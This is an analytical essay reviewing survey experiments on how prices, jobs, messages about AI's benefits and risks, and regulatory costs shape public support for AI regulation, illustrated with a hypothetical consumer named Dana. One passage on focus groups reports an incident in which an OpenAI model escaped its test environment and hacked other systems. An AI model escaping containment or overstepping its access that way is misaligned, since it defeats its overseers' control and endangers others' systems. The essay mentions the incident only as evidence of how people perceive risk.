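*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada that compared how they responded to changes in prices and jobs. Some judged scenarios in which companies adopted generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), and others judged scenarios in which companies moved work abroad. In every scenario, people were at least as sensitive to price changes as to job changes.

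The researchers described two of their 81 scenarios in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *The Coming AI Backlash*. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated 25% of factory jobs and created 25% more data science jobs. In the other, prices and factory jobs stayed the same but customer service jobs fell by 25%. Halving a price is a larger change than cutting a quarter of the jobs, so the result doesn't mean that people care more about a 1% price cut than about a 1% job loss. According to the researchers' own summary, *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (2024), job losses also reduced support for AI, and in the United States they put off Republicans more than Democrats.

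An earlier experiment gives a better idea of the size of these effects. In March 2022, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues asked roughly 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to judge a manufacturer that was introducing labour-saving technology (*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, 2024). A sixth read only about job and wage losses. Another sixth read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall. The rest saw four tables whose figures for prices, jobs and wages varied at random. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that the firm's decision was fair.

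| What people read | Average agreement that the decision was fair (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Losses only | 3.23 |
| Gains and losses, without figures | 3.68 |
| Gains and losses, with figures (all tables) | 3.37 |
| Tables with no price change | 3.19 |
| Tables with the price halved | 3.52 |
| Tables with no price change and the worst job figures | 3.09 |
| Tables with the price halved and the best job figures | 3.60 |

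Halving the price raised the average rating by 0.33 points. The firm in the tables started with 400 workers and ended with 250 in the worst case and 500 in the best. The rating was 0.51 points higher with a halved price and the best job figures than with no price change and the worst job figures. If the two effects add up, the price cut accounts for about two thirds of that difference.

These changes in opinion are modest given how much the scenarios differed. A car cost $25,000 in one table and $12,500 in another, and AI is unlikely to halve the price of most things people buy. Even the worst combination scored slightly above the neutral midpoint of 3, so it can't have outraged many people.

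People who read about the gains without figures were more favourable than those shown even the best figures. Magistro and colleagues suggest that they imagined larger gains than the tables showed. But the text without figures also described the costs more mildly, which may explain part of the difference. It left out the pay cuts mentioned in the introduction to the tables, and it didn't quote a worker calling the change devastating, as the losses-only text did. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether reading about gains made people more favourable than they would otherwise have been.

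### Is a lower price a personal gain?

Prices affect everyone, whereas job losses are concentrated in particular firms and occupations. Suppose Dana spends $30,000 a year and automation lowers the prices she pays by 2%, saving her $600. If automation also adds a 1% chance that she will spend six months without her $40,000 salary, her average loss is 1% of $20,000, or $200. A self-interested person could reasonably care more about the prices, even though losing a job is much worse than paying 2% more.

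Magistro and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results. Another is that people had heard less about how automation affects prices, so the information was newer to them. People may also have thought of other customers, since cheaper goods help poor households as well as Dana's.

People judged automation about equally fair for all four products in the tables, which were cars, planes, smartphones and vaccines. This suggests they may not have been thinking only of their own spending. Hardly anyone buys a plane, so purely self-interested people should have cared much less about its price than about the price of a phone. However, the reported result is the average rating for each product, not the effect of a price cut on each one. Comparing the effects of price cuts on planes and phones would be a better test of self-interest.

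People reacted to cuts in low-skilled workers' wages but not to rises in high-skilled workers' wages. This fits what psychologists have often found, that losses count for more than gains of the same size, but that alone doesn't explain why lower prices, which are also a gain, mattered to people. They may have felt that a benefit to all customers was fairer than a pay rise for workers who were already well paid.

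### Did cheaper goods change the policies people wanted?

The three groups in the four-country experiment differed in how fair they thought automation was, but the information had no detectable effect on their support for any of the policies Magistro and colleagues asked about. These were social spending, a basic income, guaranteed jobs, retraining, a tax on automation, and restrictions on trade, skilled immigration and unskilled immigration. Retraining was the most popular in all three groups.

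Price cuts don't help workers who lose their jobs, so a person could think the firm was right to automate and still want the government to retrain its former staff. The experiment was also better at measuring how prices affect views of fairness than how they affect support for policies. People rated fairness after each table, but rated policies only once, after all four. The published comparison is of groups that read different kinds of information, not of people who saw large and small price cuts. The list of policies also contained no safety rules, and the closest it came to restricting technology was a tax on automation.

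The later survey in the United States and Canada did ask about regulating AI. Retraining again had the most support, averaging 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by regulation, ahead of social spending, according to the essay that Vandenbroeck reposted. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports the same order, and support for regulation across the political spectrum. These rankings combine scenarios with large price cuts and with none, so they don't show whether cheaper goods reduced support for regulation.

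People's existing beliefs about prices are hard to separate from their other beliefs about AI. According to PsyPost's report on the same researchers' work, people who expect lower prices and better products also tend to think that AI will assist workers rather than replace them. When these optimists favour retraining over restrictions, either belief could be the reason. The conjoint experiments avoid this problem when measuring how people judge automation, but nobody has yet reported a comparable result from them on safety rules.

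### Can new jobs make up for an objectionable system?

Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, came closer to a policy choice by asking people which AI systems to prohibit. He surveyed 932 people in Germany, Britain, Chile, China and India in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT's release. Each person saw five pairs of "algorithms", his shorthand for AI systems, and had to choose one from each pair to prohibit. Features such as job creation, privacy and discrimination varied at random.

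The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would prohibit an algorithm, in percentage points.

| Country | High risk that respondent loses job | Creates new jobs | Takes data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| Britain | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3 | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 | +4 |
| India | +7 | −7 | +8 | +2 |

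The Indian figure in the first column is for a "somewhat high" risk. The margins of error are wide because there were fewer than 200 people per country on average. The privacy effect in Chile and the discrimination effects in China and India were not statistically significant, and the privacy effect in China and the effect of new jobs in India were borderline.

In this experiment, the new jobs were for society as a whole, while the risk of unemployment applied to the respondent and people like them. A narrowly self-interested person should have cared much more about the risk, yet the two features had effects of roughly the same size, and in Britain and China the estimated effect of the new jobs was larger. That suggests respondents were concerned about society (sociotropic concern), although some may have hoped to get one of the new jobs themselves.

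People were less likely to want an AI system prohibited if it created jobs, but this did not always offset the system's other faults. In Germany, taking data without consent and discriminating together added 39 points to the chance of prohibition, while creating jobs subtracted 13. Combining these effects makes a system with all three features 26 points more likely to be prohibited than one with none of them. The difference is 10 points in Britain and 3 in India, and in China and Chile the system with all three is no more likely to be prohibited.

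Ehret also calculated how people would treat a system that had these two faults, made choices between human lives and money, and worked in ways no one could understand. People in all five countries were no less likely than average to prohibit it, even if it created jobs and carried little risk of unemployment. Germans were more likely than average to do so. In every country, people were no more likely than average to prohibit a system with none of the four faults, even if it threatened people's jobs and created no new ones.

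These calculations add up the separate effects of each feature, so new jobs count as much in favour of a discriminatory system as a fair one. Some people might refuse to accept discrimination in return for jobs, and others might give jobs more weight when a system has no other advantages. A model that only adds effects can't detect either reaction.

Ehret also asked people to rate their approval of each system, in case some wanted to allow both, and found much the same pattern. But the results concern bans on particular systems, which are similar to the power to block a release that failed its tests, and don't show that people promised new jobs would want fewer tests. Few respondents in 2019 could have judged a chatbot's usefulness from their own experience, so they might weigh the same features differently now.

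### Adding up benefit and risk

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of uses in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 1,100 Germans to each rate 15 of 71 brief statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Participants rated each statement for personal risk, usefulness, overall value (from negative to positive) and how likely it was to come true. The researchers then tested how well a statement's average risk and usefulness ratings predicted its average value rating.

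With all ratings measured in standard deviations from the average scenario, their result can be written as:

value = 0.710 × benefit − 0.504 × risk

A scenario that was one unit riskier than average needed 0.71 units of extra benefit to offset the added risk, so benefit counted for about 1.4 times as much as risk.

These three applications and their ratings are invented. The applications' order roughly follows what Germans in this research thought of AI in medicine and in court.

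| Application | Benefit | Risk | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading medical scans | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.81 |
| Ordering the weekly shopping | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.86 |
| Deciding court cases | −0.5 | +1.5 | −1.11 |

People value the scan reader and the shopping assistant almost equally, the scan reader because it is very useful and the shopping assistant because it is fairly useful and safe. They might still want much stricter rules for the scan reader. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that perceived risk predicted support for regulating AI in election campaigns better than perceived benefit did. If the same holds here, how much people value an application is a poor guide to how strictly they want it regulated.

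Risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in value, which is very high for survey research. One reason is that the researchers were predicting average ratings. About 230 people rated each scenario, so most of their individual differences cancelled out. An individual's judgement would be much harder to predict. The questions also overlapped, since calling an application "useful" partly implies that it is "positive".

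How likely a scenario seemed to people had no significant effect on how much they valued it. In Dana's calculation, by contrast, an unlikely benefit counts for less than a certain one. People seem to have judged each scenario as if it had already happened, so the ratings can't be used to measure what they expect to gain. Someone may rate an AI cure for cancer as extremely valuable without ever expecting to see one.

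The benefit question also didn't specify who would benefit. Dana could rate the court system as useful because it would save the state money or because she has a case pending. Brauner and colleagues did not ask about regulation, so any evidence that people who value an application want fewer rules has to come from other studies.

### Convenient advice that may be wrong

Legal chatbots are available at any hour and cost almost nothing, but they can give wrong or vague advice. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 488 Germans about two legal uses of generative AI. In consultation, a person describes a dispute to a chatbot and gets an opinion or a draft document. In mediation, the system reads documents from both sides and proposes a settlement.

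European Union law classes AI consultation as limited risk and AI mediation as high risk, which brings stricter requirements. Consultation, the more convenient use, is therefore less regulated, although someone who relied on a chatbot's mistake could lose a case. Kieslich and colleagues found that people could name many benefits and risks of both uses and weighed them against each other in complex ways.

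Convenience for one person can create a risk for another. Suppose Dana's landlord uses a chatbot to write a threatening letter that misstates the law. The landlord saves a lawyer's fee, but Dana has to spend an evening, or pay a lawyer, to find out that the letter is wrong. She may want few rules if she thinks only of her own use of chatbots, but imagining herself receiving such letters gives her a self-interested reason to want them.

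People can accept a risk from AI and still support rules to reduce it. Someone might use a legal chatbot because a lawyer would cost too much, but also want its developer to be required to test the advice.

### Would better health make people want fewer rules?

If expecting to benefit from AI reduces support for regulating it, the effect should be easiest to see in medicine, because Americans are more hopeful about AI in medical research than in any other area Annenberg asked about. But none of the experiments described here told people about a medical benefit and then measured their support for regulating either medical AI or frontier AI, so the effect of health benefits on that support has to be inferred from less direct evidence.

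The four-country experiment on automation included a pharmaceutical company making vaccines, in the middle of the Covid-19 pandemic. People thought its decision to automate was about as fair as a carmaker's. If people were especially willing to accept AI's downsides in exchange for better health, they might have rated the vaccine maker's decision as fairer. But the tables offered only cheaper vaccines, not more effective ones, so this is weak evidence against a special role for health.

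Medical AI can also seem both useful and dangerous. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Novozhilova and colleagues in which people often saw AI as more beneficial in healthcare than in other areas, and one by Alessandro and colleagues in which medical uses seemed particularly risky. They also cite Gao and colleagues' analysis of Chinese social media posts about medical AI, in which negative posts mainly complained that the technology was immature or that the companies behind it could not be trusted. Testing and outside audits are meant to address both complaints, so people who hope to benefit from medical AI could have good reason to want them.

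If people react as they did in Efendic and colleagues' experiment, news of an AI-designed drug might also make AI in general seem a little safer and rules a little less necessary. But O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found only a weak link between perceived benefit and views on regulation, which suggests that such news would increase people's willingness to use medical AI more than their opposition to rules.

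The type of rule also matters. Suppose Dana's hospital wants to use AI to read her scans. A rule requiring hospitals to test such software might delay its use, but it would also protect her from a missed tumour. The audit bill may not affect the software, because a specialised scan reader need not be one of the most capable general-purpose systems. But if Dana thinks a future cure depends on more powerful systems, she would expect a ban on them to prevent that cure and the audit bill to delay it.

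She earlier put her chance of benefiting from an AI-discovered cure at 3%. If the cure would be worth 200 units to her, that chance adds 6 units to the 18 she expects from her software. The total of 24 is just below her threshold of 25, so she still supports the audit bill, assuming it would delay a tenth of both benefits.

Suppose she already has the disease. Her chance of benefiting rises to 30%, and the cure adds 60 units instead of 6. If the audit delays a tenth of her 78 units, she loses 7.8, about three times what the audit is worth to her. She therefore opposes it unless she thinks an unaudited system might produce a dangerous treatment. This makes seriously ill people and their families the most likely to turn against safety rules in the hope of a cure. A general survey would include too few of them to show this opposition.

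## Which messages about benefits and risks change support?

Warnings about AI modestly raise support for regulating it, and good news lowers that support by less, if at all. This finding comes from three survey experiments in which people read a short text about AI's benefits or risks and then answered questions about regulation. None of the texts mentioned what a rule would cost or offered readers a gain as specific as Dana's five hours a week.

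### Three speeches by an invented politician

The largest of these experiments is part of the survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy mentioned earlier. In October and early November 2024, Battiston and colleagues showed most respondents one of three short speeches by an invented politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more meaningful work, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and made both sets of predictions and promises. A comparison group of 3,304 people read no speech.

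Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, yes or no, and gave reasons. In the comparison group, 64% said yes. The table shows how each speech changed that share and the share who mentioned job losses among their reasons.

| Speech | Wanted intervention | Change in points | Mentioned job losses (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | about 61% | −2.6 | −2.9 |
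| Balanced | about 68% | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | about 71% | +6.7 | +12.1 |

A majority wanted politicians to act whichever speech they had read. The drop after the optimistic speech is the least certain of the three changes. Its p-value is 0.033 after adjusting for age, occupation and other differences, but 0.095 without those adjustments. Most of the drop came from the United States, where it was 5.7 points. Germany had a drop of 2.4 points and Italy a rise of 0.4 points, although the researchers report no significant differences between countries.

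The question is also ambiguous, because governments can intervene to promote AI as well as to restrict it. Dana could read the optimistic speech, decide the government should subsidise AI, and answer yes. The drop of 2.6 points may therefore understate how much the speech reduced demand for restrictions. Likewise, someone who answers yes after reading the pessimistic speech may want retraining rather than limits on AI.

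The speeches mainly affected people who had believed the opposite. Respondents wrote down their opinion of AI's effect on jobs before reading anything. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among those who had been pessimistic, while the balanced and pessimistic speeches increased mentions of job losses most among optimists. The workers in Golin and Rauh's study likewise reacted most to news that was much worse than they had expected.

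### Why did every speech make some policies more popular?

Respondents also chose the policies they favoured from a list of nine, and could pick any number. The table groups the policies and shows how each speech changed support for them, in percentage points, among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check.

| Policy | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger regulation or break-up of big technology companies | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
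| Redistribution, such as a minimum wage or unemployment benefits | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and workplace training | +5.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 |
| Tax credits for innovation | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.4 |
| Tax on firms that use robots | −1.6 | +0.5 | +2.4 |

Support for the last two policies roughly followed the message of each speech. Support for the first three rose after every speech, even the one that promised to promote AI.

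The most likely reason is that all three speeches said the response to technology would define the nation's character and promised government action. Someone who has just read that AI calls for a political response may pick more policies of every kind. Training also fits both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, because people can see it as preparation for new jobs or as help for those who lose their old ones.

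Differences in who finished the survey may have contributed to these increases. Readers had to answer questions about their speech correctly before they could continue, and some gave up, especially younger, poorer and less educated people. The comparison group had no speech to answer questions about, so it probably kept more people who were rushing and picked few policies. When Battiston and colleagues dropped readers who had made several mistakes, the increases grew for all three speeches. After the optimistic speech, for example, the rise in support for curbs on technology companies went from 2.4 to 4.4 points. Careful readers may take more from a speech, or they may pick more policies whatever they read. The researchers also reweighted the groups to match on age, education, income and other traits. This did not weaken their main results, but it can't correct for differences in patience.

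None of the nine policies was a safety rule for frontier AI. "Stronger regulations" meant limits on data collection, face recognition and sharing people's information without consent, so support for them is weak evidence of how people would view Dana's audit bill.

### Wanting action and asking for it

The survey then offered three petitions to politicians, one optimistic, one balanced and one pessimistic. In the comparison group, 45% were willing to sign one of them. The optimistic speech lowered that share by 3.0 points, mainly because fewer people chose the pessimistic petition. The balanced speech lowered it by 3.5 points, almost entirely because fewer people chose the optimistic petition. The pessimistic speech had no significant effect. The balanced speech therefore made people less willing to petition politicians to act, even though it made them more likely to want action.

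Hearing both sides may have left some people unsure which petition to support. This would fit the researchers' finding that willingness to sign fell among people who had no clear opinion beforehand.

Opinions and actions may also respond to different kinds of persuasion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and others had a neutral conversation. Persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least.

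Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A speech about AI might similarly persuade doubters without getting supporters to act. That could explain why the pessimistic speech did not increase signing, but not why the other two reduced it.

People were also much less likely to sign a petition than to say they would. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, about 43% of respondents said they would sign one, but only 320 people, or about 3%, did so on Change.org. Of those, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match these signatures to the speeches, so they report effects only on stated willingness to sign.

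### Good and bad news about energy

Beliefs about AI can change a lot while support for regulation changes only a little. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental costs, or nothing. The benefits group read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with energy-saving policies and cleaner power. The costs group read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Crediting the information to a scientist rather than a news article made little difference.

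Respondents gave each answer on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Question | Average with no text | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's impact on the respondent's life | 36.8 | +3.3 (not significant) | −5.7 |
| AI's impact on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
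| Subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Support for regulation changed by only about 0.2 points for each point that a text changed beliefs about the environment. This ratio was nearly the same for good and bad news.

Brodeur and colleagues' results are weaker than their abstract suggests. It states without qualification that positive messages lowered support for regulation and negative messages raised it. The researchers had predicted the direction of each effect, so they used one-sided tests, which count only chance results in the predicted direction and therefore halve the p-value. Even so, the p-value for positive messages was 0.069, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. For negative messages it was 0.027, but a two-sided test gives 0.053, or 0.103 without adjusting for respondents' characteristics.

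In the experiment, people who read the bad news ended up 9.7 points more supportive of regulation than people who read the good news, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how much either text changed support compared with reading no text.

Good news had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, partly because the subsidies were for the kind of technology described favorably in the text. People who learn that AI can save energy seem to want more of that kind of AI, and they can have it without relaxing the rules on AI companies.

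The good news did not measurably change what people expected for their own lives, so this was a test of expected societal benefit and can't show what would happen if people came to expect more for themselves. The bad news did lower expectations for their own lives, but without the adjustments this effect was about half as large and no longer significant. The sample, from a website that pays people to take surveys, also seems unusually hopeful. Respondents who read no text rated AI's impact on their own lives at nearly 37, which is much more hopeful than the answers Pew's respondents gave.

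### Articles about AI in general

An experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025 used longer texts that each covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks.

The table shows the effect of each article on scales from 1 to 7.

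| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on jobs, health care and other areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |

(The article also gives +0.24 and −0.67 for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.)

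Reading about AI's benefits made people more enthusiastic about AI but did not measurably reduce their support for regulating it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey.

The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, though. The risks article changed views on regulation about a quarter as much as it changed beliefs about AI's impact. If the same ratio held for the benefits article, it would have lowered support for regulation by about 0.1 points. The margin of error was probably about 0.16 points, so a 0.1-point drop would usually not have been statistically significant.

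People who read about the risks also agreed 0.31 points more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Taken literally, that would mean slowing releases, since nobody can foresee every problem. Warnings may therefore raise support for delaying AI at least as much as support for regulating it, but people may also have read the statement as a call for ordinary testing.

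All these figures could be distorted because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but set no minimum time for people who read only the definition. The article groups may therefore have contained a larger share of patient people, who might have different views of regulation regardless of what they read.

### Is bad news more persuasive than good news?

The three experiments used different scales, so their effects are easier to compare in standard deviations. These are rough conversions from the published results.

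| Text and question | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches; whether politicians should intervene | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Energy texts; stricter environmental regulation | −0.08 | +0.11 |
| News articles; importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.12 |

The effects of bad news are similar, although the texts and questions differed a lot, and they are small. If bad news raises support by 0.12 standard deviations, a typical reader becomes more supportive than about 55% of people who did not read it, instead of 50%.

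Good news had less effect than bad news in each experiment, but none of them proves that the difference is real. The pessimistic speech changed demand for intervention by 4.1 points more than the optimistic one did, with a margin of error of about 4. In the energy experiment, the gap was 1.2 points on a 200-point scale, which could easily be due to chance.

The ceiling problem described earlier can't explain the gap. Support for intervention started at 64%, so it had more room to fall than to rise, and the same was true of support for environmental regulation. If anything, this should have made the effect of good news look larger.

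The warnings may have been stronger texts. In all three experiments, they also did more than the messages about benefits to change what people believed or what reasons they gave. Brodeur and colleagues' good news was about energy use in buildings, while their bad news was about AI in general. Even in texts of the same length and tone, it is hard to make an 8% reduction in buildings' energy use as impressive as the electricity consumption of Ireland.

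People may also react more to less familiar news. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026), some 2,000 American and British managers watched a two-minute video. Evidence that AI displaces workers made them 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less inclined to adopt or promote AI in their teams. Evidence that AI raises productivity had no significant effect on average. Most of these managers were already positive about AI, and only 13% expected it to displace workers, so they learned little from the productivity evidence. That evidence did make managers more inclined to promote AI if their teams used it little. The experiment measured business plans, which may respond differently from views on regulation.

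The general public is more pessimistic than these managers, so good news should surprise people more, but they may not believe it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals doubted many of the claims in an optimistic script, which predicted rapid gains in health, food production and the economy.

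The consultancy found that people can disbelieve warnings too. In July 2026, it used a script that cited warnings of catastrophe from AI company leaders, which conservatives did not find convincing. In August, it replaced these warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Participants in the second round found catastrophic risks much more plausible. This is weak evidence, because focus groups are small, nobody randomised who heard which script, and other parts of the script also changed.

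Participants in the first round had supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and requiring companies to report worrying incidents. If people already favour a rule because of present-day harms, a more convincing warning about the future can add little support.

### Has anyone tested gains to oneself?

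No message experiment has yet reported whether a personal gain affects support for regulating AI differently from the same gain to others. The political speeches were about workers and the economy, and the energy texts were about the environment. The benefits article in the *Science Communication* study mixed personal and societal gains under a headline that promised better lives for everyone, so readers could have thought of their own health, other people's, or both.

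A direct test would need two texts that describe the same gain and differ only in who receives it. Dana might read in one that AI could save her five hours a week, and in the other that it could save office workers in a different industry the same amount of time. If only the first made her less supportive of the audit bill, self-interest would be a likely reason. If both did, she might have come to think better of AI.

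Researchers have come closer to this with risks. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a policy problem disrupts their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those who used it to write such a story imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the other, with 894 participants, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites.

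The researchers compared these people with some who read an expert's story on the same issue and others who used the system to write about something unrelated. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels close, compared with expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Risk feels close, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
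| Support for policy, compared with expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Support for policy, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer to almost the same degree, but they changed policy views strongly only on satellites. Many Americans already support science, so their views may have had less room to change. The second experiment also used more questions, with scales designed to avoid a ceiling effect. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject.

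The effects on satellite policy are several times larger than those of any text about AI in the three experiments above. Personal stories about AI might not work as well, because satellite security is less familiar and participants spent minutes writing rather than reading. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of making a risk personal. The expert's story about science funding described a girl whose cancer was cured, which differs from a delayed appointment in many ways besides whose life it affects.

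These stories were also about harms that a policy could prevent, so self-interest gave people a reason to support the policy. A story about Dana's saved hours would give her a reason to oppose a rule that delayed those savings. It might make the gain feel closer without changing her view of the audit bill, just as the story about the specialist did little to change views on science funding.

### Could AI become a partisan issue?

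People who disagree about AI often disagree about who will gain from it. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2024), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect workers, firms and consumers, then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. The four resulting groups ranged from optimists about both jobs and prices to pessimists who expect companies to replace workers with AI and consumers to suffer too. The pessimists favour policies that would delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans.

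According to PsyPost, these beliefs already follow party lines to some extent, and the researchers think politicians could easily exploit the division. But the study is a survey of existing beliefs, so it doesn't show how people would react if politicians tried to exploit it.

The speeches in Battiston and colleagues' study tended to bring people's views closer together. Optimists who read bad news became more worried, and pessimists who read good news became less keen on intervention. The effects did not differ significantly between people on the left and right. The researchers think this lack of polarisation helps explain why parties say so little about AI.

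The two studies may both be right, because the invented politician had no party. Voters often adopt the position of a leader they like and reject the same position from one they dislike. If a real party leader gave the optimistic speech, supporters might become more hopeful and opponents more hostile, though neither study tested this.

Some groups also reacted differently from the average. The pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.2 points among people who were not in work, education or training. A party that campaigned on the threat from AI might therefore find its most willing supporters among people without jobs. Their reaction looks more like concern for others than self-interest, although some may have been thinking of their children or of a job they hoped to find.

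### Do the effects last?

Only one of the three experiments included a later follow-up. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months after the speeches, and the groups no longer differed significantly in how many wanted politicians to intervene or in their support for any specific policy.

A smaller effect could have lasted. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them was about 5 points. The follow-up would probably have missed an effect of 3 points, nearly half the pessimistic speech's original effect. Those two months also included a US presidential election and the fall of the German government.

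Brodeur and colleagues' study and the *Science Communication* experiment measured opinions only in the survey where participants read the texts, so they don't show how long any effects lasted. In persuasion experiments on other political issues, some effects faded within days and others lasted a week or more.

Reading a single text also differs from how people learn about AI, since they may see a warning one day and an advertisement the next, for months. Repetition could sustain an effect, or people could stop paying attention. Opposing messages could cancel out. The balanced speech, which contained both, raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, while the average of the optimistic and pessimistic effects is about 2. This might mean that warnings count for more when people hear both sides, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

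Magistro plans to track beliefs about AI's effects on jobs, wages and prices by surveying 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. The project, described in Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, could show whether beliefs shift after events such as large layoffs and whether those shifts last. Because it won't randomly assign what people hear, it will be less able to show which messages caused a change.

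## Does support hold when regulation has a stated cost?

Large majorities of Americans support safety rules for AI even when told that the rules would slow its development. But when researchers tell only some participants about a cost, those participants are less supportive than the rest. The costs in these studies fall mainly on companies, the country or customers in general, so we don't know how Dana would answer if a question mentioned a delay to her own software.

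### Choosing between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, run in December 2025, shows what people put first when no cost is mentioned. Each participant compared three pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Before each set of three pairs, participants read a short text about hopes and worries. For the workplace, the hopes were higher productivity and economic growth, and the worry was that AI could replace many jobs.

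Safety proposals had an overall advantage of about 12 points, but the advantage varied widely between countries. The last column shows estimates of how often people chose safety when the two proposals had different purposes.

| Country | Effect of aiming at safety (points) | Chose safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | +21.0 | 68% |
| United States | +16.8 | 65% |
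| South Africa | +14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | +9.3 | 58% |
| India | +3.0 | 53% |
| China | +1.3 | 51% |

The effect in India, like the one in China, could be due to chance, since its range includes zero (−0.2 to 6.2 points). The main article reports this only for China, but the supplement also reports it for India. The Indian figure is especially uncertain because the survey there included too few people with less education, and the weights that correct for this count some participants 17 times as much as the average participant.

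Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about technology-driven growth, which would be an expected benefit to society. Chinese participants still agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in India). They seem to want regulation but not to mind much whether it promotes safety or innovation.

The preference for safety was also fairly mild. When participants rated their support for each proposal from 1 to 7, safety proposals scored only 0.22 points higher than innovation proposals. Participants also chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, which suggests that many had no firm view. This doesn't bias the results, because safety and innovation proposals came first equally often.

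Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chances of being chosen by 12.1 points for the workplace, 11.8 for policing and 13.7 for warfare. Most people have more to gain or lose from AI at work than from AI in war, so self-interest doesn't seem to be the main reason for the preference, although hopes and fears about work could have cancelled out. The other two features, who writes the rules and whether they apply nationally or internationally, changed a proposal's chances by only about 3 points each. These figures imply that people would rather have a safety rule written by technology firms than an innovation rule written by a government.

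Nobody told participants that safety would slow innovation, or by how much. Someone could choose safety every time and still hope to get both.

### Do people who expect to gain care less about safety?

According to the abstract, the preference for safety is strongest among people who see AI as risky, unpredictable and "personally consequential". The last phrase could describe people who expect to gain, people who expect to lose, or both. In the questionnaire, participants first said how much AI would affect them personally. Those who expected at least some effect then said whether it would be mainly positive or negative.

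The supplement shows that Lundgren and Tallberg tested their hypothesis with the second question. People who expected AI to affect them negatively preferred safety more strongly in all three areas than people who expected a positive effect. So the people who care most about safety are those who expect AI to harm them, rather than everyone with a lot at stake.

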